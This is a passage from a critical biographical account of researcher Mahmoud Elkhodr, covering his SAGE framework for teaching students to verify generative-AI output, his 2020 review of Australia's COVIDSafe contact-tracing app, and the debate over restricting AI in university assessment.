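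The marker in the audit had also designed the assessment, taught both units and led SAGE's development, so an independent marker might have reached different judgements. But bias in favour of the framework is unlikely to explain a finding this unfavourable to it. The finding also weakens the study of 18 groups, which measured students' judgement largely through the same kind of written justifications.

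### Recognition by the regulator

The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), Australia's higher-education regulator, lists SAGE resources on its Generative AI Knowledge Hub, according to CQUniversity's *Transformative approach setting standard for AI-ready universities*. The hub has a separate CQUniversity toolkit on AI in teaching, from a project led by Ritesh Chugh. Roberts calls the university's resources on the hub "benchmark documents for the sector", but this is the university's own description. The listing is a form of professional recognition, but it does not show that students learn more with SAGE.

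In their article for the university, Elkhodr and Gide write that seven peer-reviewed studies with more than 500 students validated SAGE, and that performance improved by up to 87% and critical thinking by 78% within a term. They give no source for the 78% figure. The 87% figure probably comes from the 2023 experiment, since the audit paper reports improvements of "56 to 87 per cent" for that study. If so, it refers to the rise in user-flow scores from 1.6 to 3.0 among 15 undergraduates using ChatGPT, before SAGE existed.

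## Writing for the public, from contact tracing to AI

Elkhodr's earliest known article for general readers appeared on 27 April 2020, the day after the Australian government released COVIDSafe, its contact-tracing app. Many Australians feared that the app would erode their privacy or that the government would misuse their data. In *COVIDSafe tracking app reviewed*, Elkhodr (2020) explained to readers of The Conversation how the app worked and how far it addressed those fears. About 1.13 million people had downloaded it by six that morning. The government wanted at least 40% of the population to use it, or about ten million people. Several outlets republished the review, including the news site Australian Times and the Melbourne PC User Group, a computer club.

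### How COVIDSafe worked

Contact tracing means finding the people whom an infected person may have exposed to a disease. Health workers usually do it by interviewing the patient, who may not remember every meeting and cannot name strangers. COVIDSafe was meant to help find these missed contacts by recording when two users' phones were near each other. Singapore had already introduced a similar app, TraceTogether.

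A new user entered a name, age range, postcode and mobile number. The phone then used Bluetooth to detect other phones running the app and stored a coded record of each one. If a user later tested positive, health officials could ask them to upload these records. The officials then looked for anyone who had been within about 1.5 metres of the user for 15 minutes or more, and called them.

The app also asked for "location permissions", an alarming request from a government app meant to record only contacts. Elkhodr explained that the app needed the permission to use Bluetooth, and that granting it was not the same as turning on location services. Users also had to change a battery setting so the phone would not shut the app down in the background.

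### What the review approved and criticised

Elkhodr's main finding was that the government seemed to have kept its promises about data security. The evidence was a one-hour test with Wireshark, a program that records a device's network traffic. During the test, the app sent no data to outside servers except a "handshake", the exchange that sets up a secure connection. Elkhodr called the tests preliminary and said more were needed.

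The test is good evidence that the app was not continuously sending users' contacts to the government, but the headline's claim that the government "delivers on data security" is broader than the test supports. The app was designed to upload those records only after a user tested positive and agreed, so an hour of ordinary use could not show how securely that step worked. It also could not show how well the government protected the names and phone numbers it collected at registration.

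The faults that Elkhodr named were mostly practical:

- **iPhones.** The app had to be open on the screen for Bluetooth to work, probably because Apple's operating system restricts what apps can do with Bluetooth in the background. Low-power mode might also interfere with it. The government planned a fix within weeks.
- **No way to log off.** A user who wanted to stop the app had to uninstall it or turn off Bluetooth.
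- **Battery use.** Some users worried that constant Bluetooth would drain their phones.
- **Registration.** Some users reported that the app rejected their mobile number until they switched from Wi-Fi to the mobile network.
- **Unpublished source code.** The health department had promised to release the code, subject to consultation with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, but it was unclear when it would do so or how much it would release.

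Elkhodr wrote most about the last point. With the code, outside experts could check whether the app collected personal information without consent, help fix any weaknesses, and find the cause of faults such as the rejected phone numbers. Overall, Elkhodr considered the app "a promising start" to the effort to ease lockdown restrictions.

COVIDSafe needed to distinguish a person 1.5 metres away from one sitting several seats further along. The review does not discuss whether Bluetooth could do this, although Elkhodr had found in the doctoral experiments that it measured distance unreliably.

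### How the review held up

Other specialists examined the app more closely in the same week and were more critical. The cryptographer Vanessa Teague and three colleagues took apart the Android version without waiting for the government to publish the code. They agreed with much of the official description but found that phones exchanged their exact model names without encryption, despite the assurance that all the data was encrypted. They also found that each phone kept the same identifier for two hours, compared with 15 minutes in Singapore's app. The longer period makes it easier for someone with Bluetooth receivers in several places to track a phone between them. Elkhodr's test could not have detected either weakness, because it examined traffic to servers, not the signals between phones.

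The government released the app's source code, but not its server code, on 8 May 2020, less than two weeks after the review. The same month, Parliament made it an offence to require anyone to use the app. This settled another question in the review, where Elkhodr had suggested that compulsion might be unnecessary because downloads were growing so quickly. Growth then slowed, and the app eventually had about 7.9 million registrations, short of 40% of the population.

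Elkhodr's concern about iPhones was justified. In tests that it later gave to a Senate committee, the government rated the app's performance at launch as poor when both phones were locked iPhones. When the government closed COVIDSafe in August 2022, the health minister, Mark Butler, said it had cost more than A$21 million and had found only two positive cases that manual tracing had missed. Elkhodr had identified one of the technical reasons for the app's poor results on the first day, but gave it less weight than the good result on data security.

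### Articles for The Conversation on AI

Searches under Elkhodr's name found no article about AI written for The Conversation. They may have missed some, but without such an article there is no basis for attributing any view of AI to Elkhodr's writing there.

Elkhodr may have written more for The Conversation than the COVIDSafe review. In his CQUniversity staff profile, *Dr. Mahmoud El Khodr*, he writes, "I actively write to the Conversation". That wording suggests several articles, although it might describe an intention, and it does not give their subjects. His author biography at The Conversation lists his fields as the Internet of Things, blockchain, e-health, cybersecurity and privacy, and does not mention AI.

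How the public writing began is also undocumented, including whether Elkhodr proposed the review or an editor asked for it. Elkhodr had a doctorate in location privacy, and the review appeared within a day of the release of an app that many people suspected of tracking them, so it is reasonable to infer that this expertise explains the choice of author.

### "Students are asking for AI guidance, not just policy"

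Elkhodr made his public argument about AI in an essay with Ergun Gide, which Times Higher Education published in April 2026. A similar version appeared on the blog of the Higher Education Research and Development Society of Australasia (HERDSA). They wrote the essay for university teachers, a narrower readership than the COVIDSafe review had.

Universities have responded to generative AI mainly with policies and warnings about cheating, and some have banned it. Elkhodr and Gide accept that policies are necessary, but argue that rules about when students may use AI do not teach them how to check what it produces. They propose using SAGE to teach this.

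Their evidence that students want such teaching comes from a study of 167 first-year students of information and communication technology. Of these, 51.5% asked for guidance on verifying AI output and 33.5% asked for step-by-step examples of how to question AI tools. In the HERDSA version, Elkhodr and Gide combine the two figures to conclude that a majority wanted technical skills. Adding the percentages may count some students twice, but the first is a slim majority by itself.

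The HERDSA version also reports that 45% of the concerns students described were about the clarity of policy, and that students were anxious about breaking the rules by accident. Elkhodr and Gide take this as further evidence that students need guidance and not more rules, but it could equally mean that many students want better rules, which complicates the title. A student who is afraid of accidental misconduct needs to know what the university permits, and they won't find that out by learning to verify an answer. Elkhodr and Gide do recommend that lecturers write a paragraph on what AI may and may not do in each assessment, which is a small piece of policy.

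They report that 73% of students systematically verified AI output when the task was structured to require it. 81% revised the output deeply, by rewriting it or asking repeated follow-up questions, while 14% made only superficial changes such as formatting. According to the HERDSA version, the research took place in a supervised in-class assessment. The figures are encouraging for those conditions, but they do not show what the same students would do at home, and about a quarter did not verify systematically even when the task required it.

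In the HERDSA version, 95.2% of participants said they would change how they used AI in future assessments. Elkhodr and Gide see this as a sign of a "growth mindset". This figure is harder to interpret. Students may have learned something, but they may also have been dissatisfied with their results or written what they thought a marker wanted to read. Only a later assessment could show whether they changed.

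The published accounts also disagree about how much research lies behind SAGE:

| Account | Students | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Times Higher Education essay | More than 500 | 6 |
| HERDSA version | More than 1,000 | 6 |
| CQUniversity web page | More than 1,500 | More than 40 |

The first two describe the same five Australian university campuses in almost the same words, so one of their totals is probably wrong. CQUniversity also counts research in China and the United Kingdom, and may include other people's studies that informed the framework. The smallest total fits the known research best. If no student took part twice, the 2023 ChatGPT experiment, the cybersecurity study of 105 students, the Brisbane groups in the systems analysis unit, the audit and the study of 167 students add up to about 480 people.

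### Advice to lecturers

For lecturers who want to try SAGE, Elkhodr and Gide suggest starting with the paragraph on permitted use, a short log of decisions about two or three pieces of AI output, and marking criteria that reward good justifications rather than the amount of AI use. For a full version, they advise choosing one concern that runs through every task, such as patient safety in nursing. They also recommend that students first produce something without AI, for example sketches, interview notes or manual calculations, so the lecturer can see what the AI added. They suggest giving 70% of the marks to the process of working with AI and 30% to the finished product.

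They also recommend requiring students to reject a set number of suggestions, and write that this "single design choice prevents passive acceptance". That claim is too strong, because a student who has to reject three suggestions can pick three at random and invent reasons.

The two versions differ most in supervision. The HERDSA version ends with students reflecting on their work, while the Times Higher Education essay adds a supervised "defend" step. In cybersecurity, this step might be a ten-minute exercise in scoring the risks of an unfamiliar scenario, and in programming, a short explanation of live code.

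### The case for restricting AI in assessment

A degree is supposed to certify what a graduate can do, but AI can make a weak student's work look strong. Three of Elkhodr's colleagues at CQUniversity, Meena Jha, Stephen Colbran and Ken Purnell, call this appearance of high ability "synthetic competence". According to a CQUniversity article about their work, they argue that universities must develop and certify human expertise rather than performance with AI's help.

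Another argument concerns how students learn. In CQUniversity's *Don’t let chatbots do your thinking*, Purnell, who heads educational neuroscience at the university, says that students learn by analysing, connecting ideas and building arguments themselves. If AI does this for them, they understand and remember less. Purnell cites a brain-imaging study in which students who had used ChatGPT to write essays struggled to recall their own work minutes later. Purnell does not oppose AI in general, but the argument is a reason to keep it out of some tasks even if every student uses it honestly. A student who has only checked drafts may never learn to write them.

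Elkhodr and Gide's audit of students' records strengthens the case, because it suggests that a lecturer who allows AI in take-home work often cannot tell whether the student or the AI did the thinking. Restricting AI to ungraded work and testing students without it would avoid the problem.

Elkhodr and Gide first reply that a blanket ban would be unfair to students from linguistically diverse backgrounds, for whom AI can be an "equaliser" that lets them contribute ideas without a language barrier. In the HERDSA version, they add that 46.7% of students gave confidence in English as a reason for using AI, the second most common reason. Their reply is a good argument against banning AI in a task meant to assess knowledge of networks or programming. It is weaker where the course must also certify that a graduate can write a clear report. The survey shows why students use AI, but not whether it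 narrows the gap in their results.

Elkhodr and Gide address the problem of certification with the defend step, which itself restricts AI, since students must demonstrate "independent competence". Their answer to Purnell's point about learning would have to be the work that students do without AI at the start. Both answers are sensible, but they concede a good deal to the other side. The two sides still differ over how much of an assessment should be free of AI, and the essay is least specific on this point. Elkhodr and Gide give 70% of the marks to a process that students can document unreliably or invent, and do not say how many marks the supervised step should carry or whether a student who fails it can still pass. If it counts for little, a student could pass largely on work that AI had done. If failing it means failing the assessment, Elkhodr and Gide are close to those who would allow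 AI for practice and certify students without it.
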